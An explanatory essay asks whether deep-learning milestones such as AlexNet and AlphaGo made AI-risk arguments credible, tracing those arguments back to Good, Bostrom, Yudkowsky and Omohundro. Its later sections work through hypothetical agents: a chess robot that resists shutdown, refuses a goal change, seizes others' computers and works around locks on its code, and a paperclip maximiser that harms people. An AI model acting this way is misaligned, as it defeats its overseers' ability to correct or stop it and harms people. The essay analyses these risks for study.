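# Did deep-learning progress make AI risk credible? The evidence on an explanation

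## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

AI risk is the risk that highly capable artificial intelligence escapes human control or causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Until about 2014, few people outside a small circle of philosophers, futurists and programmers took the idea seriously. Over the next decade it spread to newspapers, AI laboratories and parliaments. From 2012 onward, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers using large amounts of data and computing power, produced a series of results that even outsiders could see. One common explanation for the change in attitudes, the progress explanation, is that these visible gains in AI capability caused people to recognise AI risk.

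In 2016, while the change was happening, informed observers already disagreed about its cause. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), a paper on whether a machine far cleverer than its makers could be confined, credited the successes of deep learning with reviving talk of AI as a catastrophic risk. Shakirov (2016), in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem*, traced widespread ethical concern to recent progress in deep learning. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a doctoral thesis on the theory of ideal learning agents, credited the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and, above all, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014.

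### What people saw from 2012 onward

A neural network is made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple fixed function (a common one keeps a positive total and turns a negative one into zero). The first layer receives raw data, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the last layer gives an answer, such as a score for each possible label. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless, and training adjusts the weights using examples. A formula called the loss measures how far an answer is from the right one. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backward through the layers to calculate how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and the training program changes each weight slightly in the direction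 that lowers the loss. After millions of these steps, the network often gives good answers on data that was not used in training. Engineers choose the layout, the data and the loss, but they do not write the rules the network ends up using, and nobody can simply read those rules off the weights.

Deep learning was a decades-old idea by 2012, but according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), researchers could not make networks large and deep until hardware improved. The paper reproduces an estimate that the computing power behind leading AI systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, and then every 5.7 months until around 2015.

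The first public milestone was a contest in labelling photographs. Since 2010, programs had competed each year to sort images from ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million hand-labelled pictures, into 1,000 categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a network with 60 million adjustable numbers and 650,000 units, which they had trained on about 1.2 million images using two graphics cards built for video games. An answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up, which relied on visual features designed by hand. Specialists saw that the gap was the largest in the contest's history, but to everyone else it was a statistic about labelling pictures. Within a few years almost every serious entrant had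 switched to deep networks.

In December 2013 DeepMind, a London company, presented something easier to grasp, a program that had taught itself to play seven Atari video games. In 2015 it published a version that played 49. The program received only the pixels on the screen and the score. For each possible joystick move, its network estimated the total future points, counting distant points for less than near ones. The program usually chose the move with the highest estimate but sometimes tried a random one, and it used the points it won to correct its estimates. It had the same design and settings for every game. The 2015 version reached more than 75 percent of a professional human tester's score on 29 of the 49 games, but it scored nothing at *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must make a long series of moves before earning any points. Unlike AlexNet, which only sorted pictures, the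 Atari program chose actions to maximise a number, which brought it closer to the machines in the older arguments about AI risk.

Deep learning then succeeded at Go, a board game with more legal positions than there are atoms in the observable universe, too many for any program to search. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined two networks with a look-ahead search. One network proposed promising moves; DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. The other network estimated which side would win from any given position. The search followed only the promising lines of play. In March 2016, tens of millions of people watched AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one in Seoul. Many specialists had expected such a win to take another decade.

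### The arguments were already there

The traditional case for AI risk rests mostly on three ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not have any goals people would approve of. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which machines able to design better machines quickly surpass human ability.

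None of the three came out of deep learning. As Burden et al. recount, the mathematician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in the 1960s, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed that goal-seeking systems would develop common "drives", which Bostrom later elaborated into instrumental convergence, and Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis. Much of this work from the 2000s pictured the machine as an expected-utility maximiser, an idealised agent that scores outcomes with a fixed function, weights each score by the outcome's probability and picks the action with the highest total. These agents were planners with a goal written into them, rather than trained networks with goals that nobody had written down.

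AlexNet cannot be the reason anyone thought of an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. At most, deep-learning progress explains why people later believed the arguments or paid attention to them, and people can pay attention to an argument without believing it. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who was a student in Montreal when Bostrom's book appeared, recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that virtually all AI researchers were annoyed by the press coverage and took up the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. A count of articles or conference panels would not distinguish this kind of attention from belief.

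### Three strengths and four stages

People who say that progress made AI risk credible could mean any of three things:

- Progress was necessary. Without the gains that began in 2012, AI risk would not have won recognition.
- Progress was sufficient. Given those gains, recognition would have followed whoever wrote or paid for what.
- Progress sped up and widened a recognition already under way, which would otherwise have continued more slowly and among fewer people.

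Necessity and sufficiency are separate claims. A single clear case of recognition without progress would refute necessity, and a single clear case of progress without recognition would refute sufficiency. The claim that progress sped up recognition is harder to refute and less interesting, because almost any contribution would satisfy it. It is worth making only with a rough estimate of how much faster and wider recognition spread. The necessity claim also needs a date. If sustained advocacy alone would have persuaded governments by 2060, then progress was necessary for recognition by 2023 but not for eventual recognition, and the dispute between the necessity and speeding-up claims is about how long the delay would have been.

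Recognition is not a single event either. It has four stages, which involve different people:

1. Someone states the danger in print.
2. A specialist community holds it as a shared concern, with its own organisations and vocabulary.
3. Mainstream AI research accepts it as a legitimate subject, so that a researcher can work on it without damage to a career. This does not require most researchers to agree that the danger is large.
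4. The public and governments take it up.

All three versions of the explanation fail for the opening stage because the texts came before the progress. They also look weak as explanations of how the specialist community was founded. Burden et al. date Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute to 2000 and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, at Oxford, to 2005, although the Singularity Institute first aimed to build safe advanced AI and only later turned mainly to the dangers. Progress may still account for much of the community's later growth.

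The real dispute is over acceptance by mainstream researchers, the public and governments. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, human extinction from AI had been a taboo topic, and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) gives an example from government, a speech to the European Parliament in which European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen echoed a 2023 expert statement on the "risk of extinction from AI".

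The stages also need not happen in order. If Krueger's memory is right, newspapers took up AI risk while most researchers still scoffed at it, so some public recognition came before the field's. That order would be hard to reconcile with an explanation in which laboratory work persuades scientists, who then persuade everyone else.

### How problems win attention

Two theories from political science try to explain why governments notice some problems and ignore others, and both make usable predictions here. They were built to explain policy rather than how scientists change their minds, so they apply mainly to the last stage of recognition.

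In a 1984 book on American policymaking, the political scientist John Kingdon described problems, policy ideas and politics as three streams that flow through a political system at the same time. An issue gets onto the government's agenda when the streams join, usually during a short "policy window" and with help from policy entrepreneurs, people who invest time and money in pushing an idea. In the problem stream, Kingdon distinguished indicators, measurements that shift over time, from focusing events. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, gives rising deaths from opioid addiction in the early 2000s as an example of an indicator. It adds that officials ignore many such numbers until interest groups or entrepreneurs use them to advance something they already wanted.

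AlexNet's error rate and the growth in computing power were both indicators. Unlike opioid deaths, which are obviously bad news, a falling error rate seems like good news until someone argues otherwise. Kingdon's account therefore predicts that indicators of AI progress would do little to raise concern about AI risk without people ready to interpret them as a warning.

Whether AlphaGo's victory counts as a focusing event depends on the definition. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a reference article, describes focusing events as sudden, rare and harmful. The match was sudden and rare but harmed nobody. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) requires only that the event draw attention to something the public views as a problem, but most viewers in 2016 probably did not see a Go program as a problem. Under either definition, we would expect from Kingdon's account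 a burst of interest in AI after the match and much less interest in extinction. An AI accident with victims would be a far better candidate for a focusing event.

His framework is weak as a test because it fits nearly everything after the fact, so it is safer to use it as a list of things to look for. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found that only 334 of the 3,459 English-language articles that cited the framework from 2014 to 2022 applied it. They also repeat an earlier review's complaint that analysts use its vocabulary without agreeing on its definitions.

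The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Officials who are uncertain about a technical problem turn to such networks, often only after a crisis or shock. The experts can also cause the shock themselves, when one of their findings or reports reaches the news.

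For AI risk, this predicts that a network must exist before a shock, such as the sudden spread of chatbots, sends officials looking for advice, and that the advice they get depends on who has already organised. Countries and agencies with members of the network in advisory posts should take up AI risk sooner than others that saw the same progress. If so, progress created the demand for advice but had little effect on its content.

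Which network matters is open to dispute. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied the term to AI researchers in general and pointed to their credibility and their access to political and corporate leaders. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) applied it to a narrower group with roots in the study of existential risk and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They describe this group as sustaining itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. If governments listen to the narrower group, they can act while the field is still divided, but if they listen to AI researchers in general, the field has to accept AI risk before governments do.

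Haas adds that members of an epistemic community, unlike those of an interest group, would withdraw from the policy debate if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs. That condition is awkward for the narrower group. People who had reasoned about idealised planners and then saw trained networks come to dominate the field had at least a reason to check whether their beliefs still held.

*Who Is a Stream?* (Mukherjee and Howlett, 2015) combines the two theories by making epistemic communities the actors in Kingdon's problem stream, who turn a condition into a problem. It also reports a proposal to separate "problem brokers", who popularise a way of seeing a problem, from entrepreneurs who push a particular policy. Bostrom in 2014 fits the description of a problem broker quite well.

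### Five tests

Haas recommended a laborious way to measure experts' influence: trace what they did and when, look for other explanations of each decision, ask what would have happened otherwise, and compare places and periods with and without them. Applying this method to deep-learning progress gives five tests.

| Test | What the progress explanation predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
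| Timing | Recognition rises after the milestones, and most after the most visible ones | Recognition rises first, or stays flat afterwards |
| Testimony | People who came to accept AI risk name AI progress as their reason | They name a book, a friend or an argument |
| Proximity | People who build the new systems change their minds before outsiders do | Philosophers, physicists and donors move first |
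| Precedent | Earlier advances in AI also raised concern | Earlier advances of similar fame left no mark |
| Absence | Where AI makes no visible progress, the same arguments fail to spread | The arguments spread anyway |

Timing is the easiest test to run, but the explanation can pass it by accident, since everything that happened in 2015 came after the deep-learning advances of 2012, whatever caused it. A failure is more informative. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) dates the founding of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, with AI as its main topic, to 2012. AlexNet won its contest that autumn, so it seems unlikely that the centre's founders, an astrophysicist, a philosopher and a co-founder of Skype, were responding to it.

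Testimony can reveal a cause that no timeline would show, but people reconstruct their reasons afterwards, and "I saw the evidence" is a more flattering reason than "everyone I respected had started to worry". Members of a close network may also repeat one another's accounts. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points to the AI safety community's reliance on trust and reputation and to the danger of an intellectual monoculture. Ten similar stories from such a group are weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Testimony against a witness's own interest, such as a scientist's statement that his life's work now frightens him, deserves extra weight.

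The proximity test assumes that if the evidence was inside the networks, the people working on them should have seen it first. They also had the most to lose from saying so, and they knew best how often the systems failed. The best-known case gives mixed evidence. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning. Fortune (2026) reports that Hinton and Bengio grew increasingly concerned after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while LeCun has said that today's systems pose no catastrophic risk. Hinton had co-authored AlexNet ten years earlier. Progress does seem to have made two of the three more concerned, but it was the progress of 2022, and many outsiders had worried long before.

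The obvious precedents are earlier public successes such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997. If concern did not follow Deep Blue, a defender of the progress explanation can reply that chess programs were too narrow to count. To avoid special pleading, the defender must name the property that made the later advances different, and that property must also predict which later advances raised concern and which did not.

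The most direct way to test whether deep-learning progress was necessary to make AI risk credible would be to rerun the 2010s without it, which is impossible. The closest substitute is the period from 2000 to 2012, when the main arguments were in circulation and two organisations promoted them, but visible progress in AI was slower. If the arguments reached hardly anyone then, that would be evidence that deep-learning progress was necessary. The evidence would be inconclusive, because those years also lacked a bestselling book on the subject and much of the money that came later.

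### Other causes at the same moment

Several rival causes of concern about AI risk appeared within about three years of one another, during the deep-learning boom. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out between DeepMind's two Atari papers, so a rise in concern in late 2014 could equally be due to the book or to the Atari results. Burden et al. write that the book and the deep-learning revolution together served as a rallying cry for talent and funding. Support from famous people was another possible cause. In 2014 Stephen Hawking, who would have made headlines with or without AlexNet, joined two other physicists and the AI textbook author Stuart Russell in a widely read warning. Soon afterwards Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation devoted to such risks, for research on keeping AI beneficial.

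Ahmed and colleagues argue that the ideas also reached the mainstream in 2022 partly through the large sums that Sam Bankman-Fried committed through the charitable arm of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the same month ChatGPT came out. Public debate grew fastest after the money stopped, which is some evidence that the donations did not directly cause the 2023 surge. However, the people and organisations they had funded were still in place when reporters began contacting them.

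Some of these rival causes may themselves be results of deep-learning progress. If publishers, physicists and billionaires took an interest in AI risk because AI was suddenly in the news, then the book's sales and the donations are part of how progress had its effect, and treating them as competitors would understate that effect. Krueger's account shows how hard the causes are to separate even for one person. In *Diary of a Doomer*, he recalls that in one afternoon in 2012, deep learning cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from at least a century to a couple of decades. Yet he credits Bostrom's book with starting the conversation among his colleagues, who had watched the same progress more closely.

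Founders of AI companies are the most awkward case, because their worry about AI also led to some of the progress that made other people worry. Shane Legg had discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his doctoral thesis before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and DeepMind went on to build the Atari player and AlphaGo. Musk and others set up OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what advanced AI might do in the wrong hands, and OpenAI later built ChatGPT.

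## Texts: the arguments as written before 2012 and the machines they assumed

Most of the early arguments for AI risk were not about hand-written programs, even though symbolic AI, which builds programs from hand-written rules, logic and search, dominated the field for much of the second half of the twentieth century. If the arguments had been only about such programs, a neural network that learned to label photographs would have been a weak reason to believe them, though it might still have made people pay attention.

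### The intelligence explosion

The British mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, described an intelligence explosion in a December 1958 lecture at an IBM laboratory about the perceptron, an early neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. In the printed lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good predicted that a good enough machine, built for perhaps $100 million, could work on a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and machines would take over the problems of science and technology. He thought this could end in utopia or in the extermination of humanity, and that people should give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

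Good thought a mechanical brain would probably be of no great use until it neared some critical size, so the world would go quickly, with little warning, from having no good machines to having a great many excellent ones. This gave him an unusual reason to support the programs that others were writing to play chess and prove theorems on ordinary computers. He expected progress on them to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

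He developed the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the version that later writers quote. The argument has five steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
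4. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind.
5. People would therefore never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The definition does most of the work. A machine that beats everyone at every intellectual task also beats them at designing machines, so step 3 follows at once. Step 4 needs something more, namely that improvements do not become harder to find faster than the designers become cleverer, and Good gave no argument for that. Nor did he show that such a machine would build a successor at all. He did recall a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it would lose its job, and he replied that the machine could instead improve itself bit by bit with new equipment. (The law professor Peter Salib has since made a serious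 objection out of a similar thought, in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026).)

Danger enters Good's argument only in step 5, with the proviso about docility. He gave it half a sentence and offered no reason to expect a disobedient machine. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth 100,000 million pounds to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million Keyneses, though he added that "the sign is uncertain".

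Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely "incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry". By his figures, the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections. He calculated that even if electronic parts ran a million times faster, a machine would probably have to do an enormous number of things at once to keep up. He imagined artificial neurons with tiny radio transmitters and receivers, so that the strength of a connection would depend on how precisely two neurons were tuned to each other. The network would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, and it would have to handle ordinary language easily so that its teachers could instruct it quickly. If engineers chose the settings well, he expected the network to settle most questions of meaning without a detailed theory of semantics. An ordinary computer alongside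 it would do the more formal operations.

In outline this is closer to the AI of the 2010s than to anything in symbolic AI. The main difference from 2010s AI is how the network learns. Good started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that neurons that are often active together become linked into assemblies. In such a scheme, each connection changes according to the activity of the neurons it joins, whereas backpropagation adjusts connections to reduce the error in the whole network's answer.

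From the first text onward, worries about AI were not limited to logic programs, even before neural networks became prominent. Good's five steps, however, never mention neurons, and he conceded that massive parallelism might be unnecessary. His argument would apply equally to a theorem prover, if anyone could make one ultraintelligent.

### A forecast based on hardware

Good guessed in 1958 that a really useful artificial brain was about 20 years away, give or take a factor of 1.5. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) made the case for expecting superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in almost every field, within the first third of the twenty-first century.

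He began by estimating the brain's computing power. It has about 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 connections each, and each connection carries about 100 signals a second, each containing perhaps 5 bits. Multiplying these gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a figure a thousand times lower, 10¹⁴, by comparing the retina's edge detection with that of computer programs. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If speeds kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, computers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

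On software, Bostrom placed CYC at one extreme, an encyclopedia of facts and rules of thumb that a team had been typing in by hand for more than a decade. He thought it might have practical uses but would hardly persuade a sceptic that superintelligence was on its way. He favoured large brain-like networks that learn from cameras, microphones and conversation, and his evidence came from neuroscience. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, that region became sensitive to visual features, and people blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. This suggested to him that the cortex is a general-purpose learner with perhaps two or three learning rules. He made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would know enough about those rules in fifteen years, by 2012.

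Bostrom did not expect backpropagation to be one of them. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rose dramatically as the network grew. It also needed someone to specify the error of every output during training, and he could not see where such detailed feedback would come from outside narrow, well-defined tasks. He thought Hebb's rule might scale better, although it would have to be combined with learning by reward.

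In 2012 nearly the opposite happened. AlexNet had more than a hundred times as many units as Bostrom's limit, and its developers trained it by backpropagation. Paying people to label the photographs solved the feedback problem. Later, language models got their feedback from ordinary text, because a computer can check each predicted word against the one that actually follows. Neuroscience contributed little to any of this. Bostrom correctly predicted that learning networks would overtake hand-coded knowledge, but he was wrong about the learning method.

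This mistake supports the progress explanation. Bostrom had named a specific obstacle, and deep learning removed it. Anyone who accepted the rest of his reasoning in 1998 but believed that nobody could train a large network had good reason after 2012 to bring forward their estimate of when AI would match humans at most tasks.

The later part of his paper describes what would happen after AI reaches human level. AIs would help build better AIs, which would in turn help build still better ones. Even if the software did not improve, an AI would think twice as fast each time the speed of its hardware doubled, so after a few doublings it would be a mind of human quality running much faster than any human. A new AI could also acquire an older one's skills by copying its connection weights, which people cannot do. None of these arguments depends on Hebb's rule or on brains. Bostrom barely discussed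 the danger. He noted that superintelligence might threaten human survival, called it contentious whether suitable programming could keep it harmless, and predicted that people would probably build it whether or not its safety was guaranteed.

He later added postscripts. In October 2005 he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, exceeding Moravec's estimate for the brain, and that there had apparently been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In March 2008 he explained that he had only meant to present one side of the case, and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent. Computers had passed the lower hardware threshold without becoming noticeably smarter, and probably few people outside his circle noticed.

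### A program that rewrites itself

Several of AI's pioneers had imagined a program that improves itself. Yampolskiy (2015) quotes Marvin Minsky, who expected a rapid evolutionary process to begin once programs had "a genuine capacity for self-improvement". The most detailed early account of how this would work is probably Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), written at the Singularity Institute. It describes a "seed AI", a program with some general intelligence and access to its own source code.

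Yudkowsky first distinguished the thing that makes improvements from the thing it improves. Evolution improved our ancestors' genes without becoming any smarter. Human knowledge has grown exponentially, but the brains that produce it have stayed roughly the same. He called both processes weakly self-improving. A seed AI is a program that improves itself, so a better version is also better at programming.

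Yudkowsky did not think this would produce intelligence from nothing. An optimising compiler, a tool that rewrites programs to run faster, makes every change it knows how to make and then stops. He expected a young seed AI to behave in much the same way, with its human programmers doing nearly all the useful work. The question was whether each round of improvements would eventually open up enough new ones for the AI to continue without people, a process he compared to a row of dominoes.

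Yudkowsky gave no formula, but a simple sum illustrates the condition. Suppose each improvement makes k further improvements possible on average. One initial improvement then leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on. If k is 0.5, the total is 2, and if k is 0.9, it is 10. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A small change in k can therefore turn a modest gain into a runaway process, and Yudkowsky admitted that nobody knew where the threshold lay or how fast progress would be beyond it. His later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* recasts the problem as an economic question about the returns a mind gets from investing thought in improving its own thinking.

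Yudkowsky was more confident that AI would not pause at human level. He argued that we tend to treat human intelligence as a natural stopping point because we are the first species smart enough to ask the question. For an AI to stay at our level for long, every possible route to improvement would have to close at that level. Machines could also add hardware, share memories directly and run simple steps billions of times a second, compared with about 200 for a neuron. They might also have a sense organ for code, which human programmers lack, much as a painter might lack a visual cortex.

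Such an AI would be a carefully designed machine, with separate parts for perception, concepts, thoughts and deliberation, and its programmers would understand what each part was for. Yudkowsky blamed AI's past failures on "physics envy", the search for one simple principle behind all intelligence, and he counted neural networks among the culprits. Early enthusiasts had advertised them as working like the human brain. He wrote that the most they could fairly have claimed was a likeness to an earthworm's brain, and that even this would have been false. He called neural networks generically intelligent, as opposed to generally intelligent, because people could train them on any problem with a smooth enough path to a solution, given the computing power available. As computing power grew, this came to include more problems than he seems to have expected.

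In 2002 Yudkowsky wanted to build a self-improving AI. He wrote that he would not have published a paper on such minds if he had thought them inherently bad, and that civilisation would need smarter-than-human intelligence to survive. By November 2008, when he posted *Logical or Connectionist AI?* on the blog Overcoming Bias, he was worrying about the unsolved problem of making an AI's goals safe for people, which he called Friendliness theory.

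The post is the clearest statement of his doubts about neural networks ("connectionist" is an older word for them). He praised backpropagation as simple and effective for a wide class of problems, and thought a neural network involved deeper mathematics than a program that shuffles logical statements. But he objected to how neural networks were marketed. They had been "failing" to produce real AI for 30 years, he argued, so people should stop presenting them as the revolutionary alternative to logic. He was just as dismissive of old-fashioned symbolic AI, which he expected would never yield general intelligence, even on a computer the size of the moon. When a reader objected that he had been too kind to neural networks, he answered, "I'm no fan of neurons".

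It is debatable whether this was a prediction that neural networks would fail, since he also said that 30 years of disappointment proved nothing in particular, but it is hard to read it as a prediction that they would succeed. Deep learning therefore vindicated his warnings about powerful AI only in a very loose sense. It made powerful AI look more likely, but through an approach he had treated with some scorn.

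The same post contains an argument that counts against the progress explanation. Yudkowsky dates the perceptron to 1957 and backpropagation to 1974, and he found the step between them so obvious in hindsight that he would have guessed it took a few hours. If an easy idea took 17 years, he argued, a theory of safe AI could take decades, so people who said that AI was 30 years away were wrong to conclude that they could wait. Someone who accepts this argument can think the work urgent without any visible progress in AI.

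Bostrom adopted the idea of a seed AI but not Yudkowsky's design for one. In a short essay also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) described a machine that creates a smarter version of itself, which does the same again, each cycle faster than the last, until superintelligence arrives within weeks or even hours. He did not commit to a method. To him, approaches inspired by the brain seemed surer to work eventually, but something quite unlike a brain might succeed sooner. He did not commit to a date either, and gave real weight to superintelligence being a couple of decades, many decades or centuries away.

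### Drives from a utility function

An intelligence explosion is dangerous only if the resulting machine does things people would not want. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro supplied the missing reason to expect this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008. He argued that even an AI with a harmless goal would behave harmfully unless its designers took great care. He summarized his reasoning, using a chess-playing robot as the example, in a ten-minute talk in Memphis that he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

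The robot is an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function, U, counts the chess games it wins. With P for probability, it picks the action for which this sum is highest:

expected utility of action a = sum over outcomes s of P(s given a) × U(s)

Omohundro used no figures, but a few invented ones show how his "drives" follow.

*Self-preservation.* The robot wins ten games a day and could run for another 100 days, but its owner is about to switch it off. If the robot allows this, it wins no more games. If it resists, with a 30 percent chance of success, it can expect 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 wins. So it resists, even though its function contains no term for survival.

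*Goal preservation.* The owner offers to change the robot's goal from chess to checkers. The robot judges the offer by its current utility function. A future of only checkers contains no chess wins and scores zero, while refusing scores 1,000. The robot refuses, although it would have been content with checkers after the change.

*Resource acquisition.* With a second computer, the robot would win twelve games a day, for a total of 1,200 wins instead of 1,000. If the computer belongs to someone else, the robot still takes it when it can, because the function counts only chess wins, not effects on the owner.

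*Self-improvement.* A better algorithm helps the robot in every future game, so finding one early is worth a great deal of effort. Omohundro thought it hopeless to prevent this by locking the robot out of its own code, because the robot would treat the lock as another problem to solve and might build a second machine to do what it could not do itself.

Omohundro noted some exceptions to goal preservation. An AI might delete rarely used parts of its utility function to save memory. It might give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would set back its other goals, and show this to its rivals to deter them. If a careless designer wrote a chess robot's utility function to refer to a counter inside the robot, the robot could stop playing chess and increase the counter instead. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds the case of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

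"The Basic AI Drives" claims in its abstract that these drives will appear in sufficiently advanced AI "of any design", and in his talk Omohundro included neural nets, theorem provers and genetic algorithms. However, the paper's derivations all start from a utility function, and a neural network has no explicit one. Omohundro recognized this problem and tried to solve it.

Omohundro's argument relies on the expected utility theorem from economics. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. They will travel in circles, paying for each trip without ending up better off, and an opponent can profit by selling them the trips. The theorem says, roughly, that an agent avoids all such traps only if it behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Competition removes the inconsistencies that rivals happen to exploit.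 Omohundro argued that a machine able to inspect and modify itself would also remove the ones nobody had exploited yet, and would write out its goals explicitly so that later versions of itself would not lose them. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) describes this as convergence to a single architecture, based on utility functions and drawn from John von Neumann's work on economics, whatever design the systems started with.

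This is a real argument, but it covers fewer machines than "any design" suggests. It applies to a system that already pursues goals, can foresee the effects of changing itself, can carry out the changes, and finds them worth the trouble. AlexNet met none of these conditions. The Atari player came closer, but it could not represent the possibility that someone might unplug it. Responsible Intelligent Systems (2018), a Dutch research group's blog, made much the same objection to the chess example, since a chess program's goal means nothing outside the moves it searches. Bostrom accepted most of Omohundro's conclusions but in 2012 rejected the step about inconsistencies. He wrote that an agent that does not expect to meet cunning bookmakers loses little by holding somewhat incoherent beliefs, and saves the effort of correcting them.

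The drives don't depend on a utility function, though. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) still derived them from maximising expected utility, but elsewhere on his website, Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro reduced each to a single sentence that doesn't mention a utility function. If your goal is to play good chess and more resources would help, for example, you should try to get more resources. That is ordinary means-ends reasoning, and it applies to a person or a company as much as to a maximiser. A utility function makes the drives stronger, because a person who wants to play good chess also wants other things, gets tired and eventually stops, whereas a strict maximiser with a single goal does not.

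### Any goal, the same means

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gave the case for AI risk its standard form. It divided the case into two theses, both about an agent's final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, and its instrumental goals, which it pursues to achieve its final goals.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so almost any combination of the two is possible. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Since such skill can serve any purpose, the thesis follows fairly directly from the definition.

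Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. A very simple mind may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also argued against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is right and act on it. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, moral knowledge need not change a machine's goals. If he was wrong, the machine might still have other desires strong enough to override that knowledge, or it might plan brilliantly without being able to recognize moral facts. Bostrom borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. We may call him irrational, but he could be an excellent planner.

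The thesis concerns what is possible. A footnote makes clear that the thesis does not establish how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain instrumental goals, because these raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom discussed five. Self-preservation and resource acquisition match Omohundro's drives, and "goal-content integrity" is Bostrom's name for goal preservation. The others are cognitive enhancement and better technology. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People commonly file tax returns because it helps them get other things they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

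He also noted exceptions to this thesis. Becoming smarter is not always worth the resources it takes, and he gave the example of the sea squirt larva, which attaches itself to a rock and digests part of its own brain. Agents that face equally strong rivals may find no resources left to take. The thesis applies most strongly to a single superintelligence that has no serious opposition and can expand with little effort.

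Bostrom's best-known example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Rough arithmetic, which is not in his paper, shows why this goal leads to extreme behavior. Suppose the AI runs a factory under human supervision and will make a trillion paperclips in its lifetime. The Earth contains about 2 × 10²⁴ kilograms of iron, enough for 2 × 10²⁷ paperclips of one gram each. Assume that if the AI tries to seize all of the iron and fails, it makes no more paperclips. Trying still gives a higher expected total whenever the chance of success is better than about one in two quadrillion. The AI would have reason to harm people without hating them, because they might switch it off or change its goal, and because they are made of useful matter.

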